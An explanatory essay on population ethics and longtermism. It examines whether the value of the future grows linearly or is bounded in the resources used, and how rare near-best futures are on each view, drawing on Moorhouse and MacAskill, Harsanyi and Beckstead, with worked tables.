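# Bounded and unbounded value, and how many good futures count as nearly the best

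## How the value of a future is measured

Much of the work on the value of the long-run future belongs to longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal for what people should do now. Humanity could die out within a few centuries, last a billion years on one planet, or settle other stars and grow far larger than it has ever been. Views differ on how much value the extra size would add. On some views, a future that is twice as large, with parts that are equally good, is twice as good, without limit. On others, value levels off as size grows, so a modest good future already has most of the value that any future could have.

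Which of these views is right affects what to prioritise. If a great many futures are nearly as good as the best one, people who want the future to go well can do the most good by preventing extinction. If very few are, survival is only part of what is needed, because a civilisation could flourish by every ordinary standard and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have.

### Gambles as a yardstick

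*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to define a future's value as a fraction of the best future's value. A future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 chance of the best future or extinction. It has more than half if it is better than that gamble, and less if it is worse. Other odds define other fractions, so a future exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction has a tenth of the best future's value.

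The scale gives extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A future F between these two has the value v(F) = p if getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. Futures worse than extinction get negative values by the same method. For example, a dystopia has the value −1 if a coin toss between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

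The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, with only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one, rather than the best future that physics allows. In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill (2025) bases these probabilities on the beliefs of an imaginary observer who is far better informed than anyone today but still cannot predict chaotic processes. If the percentile came from a reader's own present beliefs, the reader could never discover that the best feasible future is better than they had thought. The definition also ties the benchmark to one particular future, because otherwise an action that improved every possible future would also raise the benchmark and seem to achieve nothing.

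A future with a value above 0.5 is a mostly-great future, and one above 0.9 is a near-best future, or eutopia. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

### What the yardstick assumes

The method gives consistent numbers only if the comparisons behind it are compatible with one another. Four conditions are enough to ensure this, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made them the axioms of expected-utility theory. The conditions apply to prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

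- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.

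Continuity and independence together turn a ranking of futures into a measure of their value. Continuity guarantees that each future has a probability p, its value, at which it is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Independence means that replacing a future within a larger gamble with its equally good mixture of the best future and extinction leaves the larger gamble just as good. For example, a prospect with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 40% chance of a future worth 0.2 is as good as a 38% chance of the best feasible future (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38) and extinction otherwise. The value of any prospect is therefore the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so values defined by this one kind of gamble apply in every other decision.

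These axioms concern which prospects are better, not what anyone ought to do. Someone can think a risky prospect is better than a safe one and still think it wrong to take large risks on behalf of others. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore apply the scale to many non-consequentialist views, on which right and wrong don't depend on results alone.

Because this measure defines value through gambles, its numbers depend partly on attitudes to risk. Suppose someone believes that the best future would contain a trillion times as much happiness as some smaller one, yet judges the smaller one for certain to be better than an even chance of the larger. On this measure, that person gives the smaller future more than half the value of the larger. A critic could fairly object that the definition combines how much good a future contains with whether it is wise to risk that good. MacAskill acknowledges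 this in passing when he describes an upper limit on value as one form of risk aversion.

Some views do not fit on the scale at all. The plainest cases reject completeness, the assumption that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equal. Someone may hold, for example, that a small, wise, traditional society is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a vast civilisation of artificial minds. Asked what chance of the best future would make a gamble on it as good as the small society, this person might say that the society is better when the chance is below 30%, that the gamble is better when it is above 80%, and that there is no answer in between. The method requires a single probability, and this person can give only a range. MacAskill calls completeness a "very substantive assumption" and leaves the effect of widespread incomparability to further work. He also cites a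 proof by the philosopher Erik Carlson that certain incomplete views still permit measurement on a ratio scale.

Other views violate other axioms. Continuity fails if any chance of some supreme good, however slight, is better than any amount of ordinary happiness. An ordinary happy future is better than extinction, but a gamble between the supreme good and extinction would always be better still, so no probability makes the gamble and the happy future equally good. A view that gives extra weight to a gamble's worst possible result violates independence. Some philosophers reject the notion of impartial goodness altogether, so they have no ranking of futures to put numbers on. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not call these views unreasonable, but their conclusions do not apply to them.

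### Common-sense utopia

A standard test case for these definitions is Moorhouse and MacAskill's Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, people have reversed the damage to nature, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The society stays within the solar system.

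On this scale, Common-sense utopia counts as a mostly-great future if having it for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity. Most people would probably say at first that it is much better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the contrary view does not seem obvious to them either. If most good-looking futures score below 0.5, one should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that would be wonderful to live in.

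A view is easygoing if it places many futures near the best one and fussy if it places few there. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the terms using a reasonable spread of probabilities over futures in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever outcome is best. The less probable mostly-great futures are under those conditions, the fussier the view. Their example of "very unlikely" is a probability below 1%. The restriction on effort separates how rare mostly-great futures are from how well people aim for them, so a fussy view is compatible with optimism if future people will work out what is best and pursue it.

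### How much there is to use

Two futures can differ in quality or in size. Size depends on resources, meaning the matter, energy, space and time that a civilisation can use, and the supply is limited. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls everything that an action on Earth could ever influence the "affectable universe". Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, a light signal that leaves Earth today can reach only the galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe are within that distance, and about three more galaxies become unreachable each year.

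Ord calculates from an estimated density of galaxies that the region holds around 17.5 billion of them, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. He puts the region's boundary at a redshift of 1.8, where redshift is the amount by which cosmic expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. A chapter on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same figure. These results assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy has constant density. Some alternative models would also leave a finite number of galaxies in reach, while others would give completely different results.

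Moorhouse and MacAskill use 10^22 for the number of stars, which is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005) estimated in *A Map of the Universe* that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. The number of stars also stands in for resources in general. Stars hold a small part of all matter, but matter is spread evenly enough at the largest scales for the star count to track the rest. Ord stresses that it is very unclear whether any civilisation could harness most of this matter.

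### Three ways value can grow with size

Value is linear if it is proportional to the resources put to the best use. There are several arguments for this view in impartial ethics. Value is concave if each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, and bounded if it cannot exceed some fixed limit, however large the future. The table compares three toy functions of r, the number of stars in good use. The scores are calculated directly from these functions, with the logarithm divided by its value at 10^22 stars (about 50.7) so that using every star scores 1.

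| Future | Stars (r) | Linear: r | Concave, no limit: ln(1+r) | Bounded: 1 − 2^(−r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 10^-22 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| Ten stars | 10 | 10^-21 | 0.047 | 0.999 |
| A full Milky Way | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 | 0.53 | 1 (almost exactly) |
| Half of all reachable stars | 5 × 10^21 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 (almost exactly) |
| All reachable stars | 10^22 | 1 | 1 | 1 (almost exactly) |

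Each score is also the probability of getting the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, that would be exactly as good as the future being scored. For Common-sense utopia, that probability is 1 in 10^22 on the linear function, about 1.4% on the logarithmic function and 50% on the bounded function. Reluctance to accept trades at odds like 1 in 10^22 is a main motive for using the other two functions.

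The inputs are rough, but the pattern does not depend on them. The figure of 5 × 10^11 stars for the Milky Way is 10^22 divided by 20 billion galaxies. In *How many stars are in the Milky Way?*, an article on Space.com, a scientist on the European Space Agency's Gaia mission gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. ESA equates Gaia's almost two billion stars with about 1% of the galaxy, which implies some 200 billion. Using that number changes the 0.53 in the table's middle column to 0.51. The table also assumes that the best feasible future uses every star, though a future at the 99.99th percentile may well use fewer. It counts every star as equally well used, so if Common-sense utopia does not make the best use of its single star, its linear score is even lower.

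The middle column shows why "concave" and "bounded" should not be used interchangeably. The logarithm flattens but never stops rising, and beyond the first few stars every doubling adds the same 0.014. On the logarithm, a future crosses the mostly-great line at about 10^11 stars, the low end of estimates for the Milky Way alone. If the reachable universe turned out to hold 10^44 stars, the full Milky Way's score on the logarithm would drop from 0.53 to 0.27, because the best feasible future would have improved. On the bounded function, its score would stay at almost exactly 1, because there was almost nothing left to gain.

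Whether a bounded view is easygoing depends on how its limit compares with the resources within reach. The general form of the bounded function is 1 − 2^(−r/h), where h is the number of stars that takes a future halfway to the limit. The table uses h = 1. With h at ten billion, a full Milky Way still scores almost 1, but Common-sense utopia falls to about 7 × 10^-11. With h at 10^30, even the whole affectable universe gets only a minute part of the way to the limit, so the function is practically linear for every decision humanity could face. If scores are rescaled so that all reachable stars score 1, Common-sense utopia again scores 10^-22, and half the stars score 0.5 to eight decimal places.

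This also qualifies a step in Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument. They set aside unbounded concave views partly because they take them to be fussier than bounded concave views. That is right when the limit is low, as the row for Common-sense utopia shows. But when h is 10^30, the bounded view is fussier, since it gives Common-sense utopia a value of 10^-22 and the logarithm gives it 0.014.

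## Why impartial ethics makes value proportional to resources

Linear value gives Common-sense utopia a score of 10^-22, which few people would accept on first hearing. The case for linear value starts from impartial ethics, on which everyone's good counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. Suppose a civilisation has made the best possible use of one galaxy and then gains another just like it. It can support as many people there, with equally good lives. Those lives matter no less for being further away, so two galaxies are worth twice as much as one. The same reasoning applies to every further galaxy.

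### The replication argument

The argument has four premises.

- Impartiality: where or when something happens makes no difference, in itself, to how good it is.
- Copies: a second world just like a good one adds as much value as the first did.
- Addition: the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts.
- Constant returns: twice the resources can support twice as many worlds of the same quality.

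Let V(R) be the greatest value that anyone could get from resources R, and suppose R is divided into n equal parcels of size r. Copying the best use of one parcel n times produces n × V(r), so V(R) is at least that much. If the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parcels, V(R) is also at most that much, because no parcel can contribute more than V(r). So V(R) = n × V(r), and value is proportional to resources. Someone who thinks that value levels off has to reject the lower bound, for instance by holding that later copies are worth less, and someone who thinks that a whole can be worth more than its parts has to reject the upper bound.

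Diminishing returns from most uses of resources don't undermine the argument, because V(R) is the value of the best use and only one use has to scale. The parcels can also be any size. If the value of a society depends on how its members relate to one another, a parcel can be a whole planet or galaxy, and the premises have to hold only between parcels.

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead applies the same approach to time. He divides history into periods of, say, a hundred or ten thousand years and assumes that the value each period adds is largely independent of what happens in the others. Some people think the shape of history also matters, such as whether things are improving, how varied the ages are, and whether traditions survive. Beckstead counts such goods within a period but not across periods. He presents this as an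 approximation for estimating the value of very long futures, not as a final theory.

Economists often reject impartiality about time by discounting future benefits at a constant yearly rate. Discounting would defeat the argument, because at 5% a year, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only 21 such years. Beckstead argues against discounting with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering the same injury. At a 5% rate, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, which is very hard to believe.

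Economists have two main arguments for discounting. One is that people want to discount the future and governments should follow their wishes. Beckstead answers that this argument is about what governments should do once people have decided, not what people should decide. The other is that without discounting, the present generation would have to give up far too much for later ones. That follows only if people must always do whatever is best, and Beckstead thinks it more sensible to limit that duty than to say that a child's injury matters less because it happens later.

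### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument relies heavily on adding up value across people, and several theorems derive this addition from premises that look weaker. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best known of them in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people facing risky prospects. Suppose that each person's good and the overall good all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that the Pareto condition holds, meaning that if two prospects are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for everyone, it is better overall. Then overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual values.

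Suppose Ann and Ben are both ill, and each could gain ten healthy years. In the first prospect, a coin toss decides whether both of them gain the years or neither does. In the second, the toss decides which one of them gains. Each has a 50% chance either way, so the prospects are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall. Adding up the gains gives the same result, since the expected number of gains is one in both prospects. The bounded function 1 − 2^(−r), where r is the number of gains, conflicts with this because it assigns 0.375 (half of 0.75) to the first prospect and 0.5 to the second. Any other function that flattens as gains accumulate also ranks the second prospect higher.

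Many people would also rank it higher, because it rules out the case in which both lose. A defender of concave value can therefore reject the Pareto condition, but must then say that one prospect is better than another even though it is better for nobody.

The theorem does not fix the weights. It allows Ann to count ten times as much as Ben, so equal treatment requires a further symmetry condition. Even with that condition, equal weights are meaningful only if one person's units of good can be compared with another's, because doubling the numbers that measure Ann's good and halving her weight leaves every comparison unchanged. This is less of a problem for replication than for utilitarianism in general. Two exact copies of a person have the same good in the same units, so impartiality is enough to give them equal weight.

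Philosophers and economists also dispute whether the numbers the theorem adds up measure wellbeing in the ordinary sense, since those numbers come from how gambles compare. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls the worry that they don't "the standard objection", a name the philosopher John Broome gave it. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed it hardest. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replied that "wellbeing" never referred to a separate, precise quantity that the numbers could fail to measure. The dispute matters little for the value of futures, because the scale from extinction to the best feasible future already measures value by gambles, and linear value on this scale requires a sum of numbers of that kind.

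A more serious limit is that Harsanyi's group is fixed, while copying a world creates new people. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) proved a result that also covers changing populations. They assume that a prospect is better for a person if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wellbeing and a better chance of reaching some. They also assume that a prospect is better overall if it is better however chance turns out. With a few other axioms, it follows that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected total wellbeing. They derive expected-utility theory for society as a whole rather than assuming it, so doubts about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at that level do not block the result. They apply the assumption about individuals only to people who are certain to exist,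 so the proof never has to compare a person's life with never having lived.

### Ancient Egyptians and unaffected lives

Another argument for adding up value starts from the idea that some facts should not affect a decision. Average utilitarianism holds that a population is better the higher its members' average wellbeing. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, having a child makes the world better only if the child will be better off than that average. To decide on that basis, a couple would need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces this Egyptology objection to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981. Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

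In Beckstead's version, world leaders commission a study and conclude that an asteroid deflection system is well worth its cost, mostly because of how it would benefit future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from an older civilisation, now out of reach, in which vast numbers of people had wonderful lives. The leaders decide that the system is much less important than they thought, because the universe has already had so much value. Most people would find that unreasonable, but it follows from many views on which extra lives have diminishing value.

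Such views violate separability, the condition that how good a change is does not depend on people or places it leaves untouched. Together with some standard axioms, separability requires a view of population to take the form that economists call critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) first derived in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*. On this view, the value of a population is the sum of g(w) − g(c) over all its members, where w is a person's lifetime wellbeing, c is a critical level that a life must exceed to make the world better, and g is a function that rises with wellbeing. If g is a straight line and c is the level of a life that is neither good nor bad, the result is total utilitarianism. If c is higher, adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. If g flattens as wellbeing rises, the view gives extra weight to the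 worse off.

For n people who all have wellbeing w, the sum is n × [g(w) − g(c)], which is proportional to n whatever the shape of g. Giving priority to the worse off therefore makes value concave in each person's wellbeing but leaves it linear in the number of people. Since n lives of a given quality take resources in proportion to n, the greatest attainable value grows in proportion to resources, as long as resources can support some lives above the critical level. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives this result as one of two theoretical reasons to expect people to have linear preferences. The other concerns how much good already exists elsewhere in the universe.

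Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived the same family from a condition that concerns only the dead. It says that a comparison of two futures must not depend on how well the dead fared, though it may take some account of history in other ways. Their result also rules out discounting, so impartiality about time follows from their axioms and need not be assumed.

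Because total utilitarianism is linear in numbers, it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, although its members' lives are barely worth living. A positive critical level avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might then be worse than nothing. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *The axiomatic approach to population ethics*, examined several other families of views that escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Those that also give priority to lives worth living escape it by violating an independence condition similar to separability.

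A bounded value function can avoid the Egyptology objection, so the objection does not by itself show that value is linear on the scale used to evaluate gambles. One such function is 1 − 2^(−r), where r is a sum over all lives. If past people contributed a and an option now would add x, the value is 1 − 2^(−a) × 2^(−x). A larger a shrinks the differences between all present options in the same proportion, so it never changes which option is better, even when x is uncertain. With this function, nobody has to study Egypt before deciding whether to have a child, and Beckstead's leaders have as much reason to build their system after the discovery as before it. The logarithm ln(1 + r) lacks this property, because a larger a makes people more willing to gamble with the future.

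Separability has a weaker and a stricter version. The weaker version requires only that the past never reverse a choice. The exponential function satisfies it, so ruling that function out requires Harsanyi's Pareto condition, which the function violated in the case of Ann and Ben. The stricter version requires each parcel of resources to add the same amount of value whatever exists elsewhere, and only linear views satisfy it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean the stricter version when they write that only linear views are separable.

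Tarsney and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from the Egyptology objection. Someone may think that inequality is bad between people who trade with each other or share a political community. On that view, it might be wrong to create a person with a slightly positive life who would be far worse off than everyone around them. This violates separability, but it is not absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is, because the new person would have ties to their neighbours but not to the ancient Egyptians. The exception weakens the case for separability between all pairs of people, but it does little to help a critic of linear value. Linearity at cosmic scale needs separability only between parcels, and societies in distant galaxies can each be a parcel because they share no trade or politics.

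### When the population is fixed

In the argument from copies, extra resources create more value by supporting more people. If the number of people is fixed, doubling their resources would not come close to doubling their wellbeing, because food, shelter and comfort all bring diminishing returns. Advanced technology could change this. If people could extend their lives indefinitely and each happy year added as much as the last, one person's wellbeing would grow in proportion to the resources that kept them alive. Larger and more complex minds might also be capable of far better experiences than human ones. Both possibilities are speculative. On the total view, value can grow in proportion to resources without either, because where longer lives bring diminishing returns, the same resources can support more people.

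Strict person-affecting views offer a moral reason to insist on a fixed population. On these views, creating a happy person is not good in itself, because nobody would have been worse off without it, so copies of good worlds would add nothing. Beckstead thinks these views give implausible results about human extinction. They also give no reason to prefer either of two futures that share no members with the present or with each other, even if everyone in one lives superbly and everyone in the other has a life barely worth living. Moderate versions count a new person's good at some fraction of an existing person's. The argument still holds on these versions, because even if the fraction is a tenth, a million extra worlds are worth a million times as much as one.

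### Average utilitarianism

Value can be linear in resources even on average utilitarianism, although doubling a population at the same level of wellbeing leaves the average unchanged. Suppose that N people live whatever happens, with a combined wellbeing of W, and that one further being's wellbeing can grow in proportion to the resources it receives. With R units of resources, its wellbeing is aR, where a is a constant, and the average is (W + aR) / (N + 1). This is linear in R, as value is on the total view, though each unit adds only 1/(N + 1) as much. The best future then gives almost all resources to that one being.

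Whether average utilitarianism is bounded depends on whether there is a limit to how well a single life can go. If there is, the average cannot exceed that limit. A modest future would then be close to the best if its members all lived near the limit and greatly outnumbered the people who came before them.

The bounded version has serious problems as a way to avoid linear value. Besides facing the Egyptology objection, it sometimes implies that adding miserable people is better than adding happy ones. Tarsney and colleagues give an example with ten people at a wellbeing of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 8.5.

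The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed in 2023 to average wellbeing within each generation and then add up the generations. This view accepts half of the replication argument, since another good generation adds value but a second population living at the same time as the first, with the same average, adds none. Under Grill's proposal, today's parents don't need to consider how well the ancient Egyptians lived when deciding whether to have a child, but a parent in ancient Mesoamerica would have had to, because the Egyptians were her contemporaries. The proposal also makes value depend on which people in distant galaxies count as contemporaries, and in special relativity the order of events that far apart can depend on the observer's motion.

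The most damaging case involves three people, two in the first generation with wellbeing of 21 and 31 and one in the second with 11. The generations' averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 were instead born in the second generation, and all three people were one unit worse off, the averages would be 30 and 15, which sum to 45. The outcome would count as better even though everyone is worse off.

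### When a copy is worth less, or the whole worth more

A duplicate life might be worth less than a new one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that one mistake a civilisation could make is to create a future of identical lives, each perfected on its own terms, which would lose almost all its value if diversity matters. But the premise about copies does not require them to be exact. The second galaxy can hold a world as good as the first and quite unlike it, so returns diminish only if good worlds that differ enough begin to run out. Whether they would is one of the main questions about limits on value. Discounting duplicates also brings back a form of the Egyptology objection, because saving someone's life on Earth would be less valuable if that person had a perfect double in a galaxy that no signal could ever reach.

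On holistic views, a whole with the right arrangement is worth more than the sum of its parts. Value is still proportional to resources if the arrangement fits inside a planet or a galaxy, because each planet or galaxy can be counted as one unit. If the value lies in the pattern of the entire future, value can be superlinear, so that doubling the resources more than doubles it. Fewer futures then count as nearly the best than on linear views. If value grew with the square of the number of stars, half the stars would give a quarter of the best future's value, and a mostly-great future would need more than 70% of them.

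MacAskill sets superlinear views aside as "ultra-fanatical" because they imply we should accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. This objection holds only if value rises very steeply with resources. On Ord's figures, a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of 17.5 billion beyond reach. If value is the square of the number of galaxies, avoiding that delay would justify an extinction risk of at most about one in three billion, compared with one in six billion on the linear view. If each additional galaxy doubled the value of the future, losing three would remove seven-eighths of it, and avoiding the delay would justify almost any extinction risk below 87.5%. The stronger objection to mild superlinear views is that they violate separability, since what happens in one galaxy would matter more if distant galaxies were flourishing.

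### Whether twice the resources make twice the copies

The assumption of constant returns is partly empirical. Most resources have diminishing returns at familiar scales, while a larger civilisation might have increasing returns from specialisation and trade. MacAskill assumes that both effects level out at the largest scales, so he calls total utilitarianism "approximately" linear.

He also describes three aims that could give even a classical utilitarian diminishing returns. The first is to maximise the probability of creating infinite value. A civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. The second is acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. The third is trade with beings who might be running our universe as a simulation. In both kinds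 of trade, a civilisation would start with the most valuable or most probable partners, so later trades would add less.

MacAskill doubts that these aims would make good futures easier to reach, since a civilisation would still have to devote itself to something very specific and unusual. It is also unclear whether returns would diminish. If resources can produce infinite value, then more of it is still better on some ways of representing infinite quantities, and a classical utilitarian would again want to use all the resources within reach.

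## How few futures come close to the best if value is linear

If value is proportional to the resources put to their best use, a civilisation can lose value in two ways. It can leave resources unused, or it can spend them on something much less valuable than the best use. The value that a use produces per unit of resources is its value-efficiency. A future's score is then the product of two fractions:

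score = share of resources captured × average value-efficiency as a share of the best

A civilisation that captures half the reachable galaxies and uses them a tenth as well as possible scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so a mostly-great future needs both above 0.5, and even 70% on each gives only 0.49. A near-best future needs about 95% on each. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, gives the example of hedonistic total utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. On that view, almost every reachable galaxy would have to go to the beings that get the most joy out of each unit of resources.

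If the best feasible future captured only 80% of the stars and used them half as well as physics allows, its product would be 0.4, and any future above 0.2 would count as mostly great. The less the best feasible future achieves, the easier it is for other futures to come close to it.

The first condition depends heavily on the early settlement of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that in this period people will claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever have. If everyone alive at the time received an equal share with little chance to trade it, many galaxies could go to people with no use for them. Some environmentalists might want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which a total utilitarian would count as an almost complete loss. But galaxies that humanity leaves alone are not wasted if another civilisation would use them well.

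### Why the best use might be far better than the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value-efficiency is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources produce far more value per unit than almost all the others. On a linear view, each parcel of resources counts separately, so, barring exact ties, the best future repeats the single most valuable arrangement of matter as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet whose history lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. There are astronomically many possible uses, and they suspect that most are worth practically nothing.

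Part of their evidence is that many quantities are fat-tailed, including wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. This is fairly weak support. Wealth and citations grow partly through feedback, because money earns more money and well-known papers attract more readers. Nothing similar connects the value of one use of matter to the value of another.

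A better reason is that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and the one at the 99.99th percentile scores 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures score at least half of 0.64. If the factors are averaged instead of multiplied, about 62% of futures score at least half as much as the one at the 99.99th percentile. The model therefore supports a fussy view only if failure in one respect cancels success in the others, and whether it does is a moral question that the model cannot settle.

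### What people say about their best experiences

Extreme experiences offer more direct evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that both men were exaggerating. They add that the two had very similar brains, so minds of other kinds might be capable of much more.

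They also cite a pilot survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), whose paper *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* tested whether the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to recall their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains, and to say how many times more intense the first of each pair was than the second. They received 110 responses, removed 13 that were probably from bots or not serious, and kept 77 clear answers on pleasure and 77 on pain for the main comparison. The median ratio was 2 for both. If each step down the scale halved the intensity, seven steps would cover a hundredfold range.

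Two numbers from the top of each person's scale are weak evidence about the steps below. The respondents also had to put numbers on old memories, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that some may have exaggerated. Each person had already rated the experiences from 0 to 10, and 88% of respondents stated a larger ratio for pleasure than those ratings implied. The researchers attribute this to people squeezing extreme experiences into the top of the scale, but it is just as possible that the stated ratios are too high.

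Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a lognormal one, which has a longer upper tail. The lognormal version matched the answers better. However, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match concerns the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure intensity, not value-efficiency. An experience that is twice as intense but takes twice the energy to produce is no more efficient. Nobody asked how much energy the experiences took, and the answer for human brains might not apply to designed minds.

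### How much depends on the spread

As a simple model, suppose value-efficiency is lognormal, so that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, and let σ be the standard deviation of that logarithm. If σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of uses are within a factor of 1.6 of the median use. If σ is 2, about two-thirds are within a factor of 7.4. The table treats the use at the 99.99th percentile as the best. That use is e^(3.72σ) times as efficient as the median.

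| σ | Best use compared with the median use | Uses at least half as efficient as the best | Average efficiency as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 times | 99.9% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 17% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 6 times | 1% | 18% |
| 1 | 41 times | 0.12% | 4% |
| 2 | 1,700 times | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The third column is the chance of meeting the efficiency condition if a civilisation devotes everything to one use picked at random. The last column is roughly what it would score if it captured every star and spread its resources over very many random uses. On these assumptions, the median use is at least half as good as the best only if σ is below about 0.19, so a modest spread is enough to make mostly-great futures rare. The share of attainable value lost ranges from about four-fifths at σ = 0.5 to more than 99% at σ = 2. Nobody has measured this spread, and the lognormal shape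 is only a convenient assumption.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument holds even if we don't know whether the distribution is fat-tailed, because someone who is unsure should combine the possibilities, and the combined distribution is itself fat-tailed. Suppose a person is 99% confident that σ is 0.5 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 2, with the same median in both cases. The 99.99th percentile of the combined distribution is about 105 times the median, compared with 6 times if σ were certainly 0.5, because almost all of the far tail comes from the unlikely case.

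That calculation describes the person's expectations, though, and there is still a 99% chance that the best use is only about six times as good as the median one. In that case, the median use scores 16%. The small chance of a fat tail makes it more important to find the best use, because the 1% case contributes nearly three-quarters of that use's expected value. But that small chance is a poor reason to think that ordinary uses will turn out nearly worthless.

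### People don't choose at random

The table also assumes that resource uses are drawn at random from all possible uses. But people usually choose to use resources for things they value, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge. If what they want is close to what is actually valuable, they will do much better than chance.

How much better future people do depends on how closely their standard of value matches the correct one. Suppose they search hard enough to find the 99.99th-percentile use of resources by their own standard, and the logarithms of efficiency by the two standards have a correlation of ρ, where 1 is perfect agreement. They would typically get a share e^(−3.72σ(1−ρ)) of the best efficiency, where σ is the spread of the logarithms. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 69% at σ = 1 and 48% at σ = 2. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 16% and 2%. So nearly correct values may be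 enough when the spread is moderate, but not when it is wide.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, argues that much of the current agreement between people with very different moral views exists because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement therefore may not show a high correlation between their ultimate aims. As technology lets people pursue those aims directly, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look less and less like one designed to satisfy preferences. The essay compares this to two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

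A different criticism is aimed at the idea of a single best arrangement. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the assumption that a theorist can derive the best future, and argues that value comes into being as people develop through contact with others unlike themselves. Some of this is compatible with a linear view, because the unit to repeat can be a whole varied civilisation, but the claim that there is no ranking of uses of resources until people have lived them is hard to reconcile with it. MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision now, because he thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

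### A narrow target can still be a likely one

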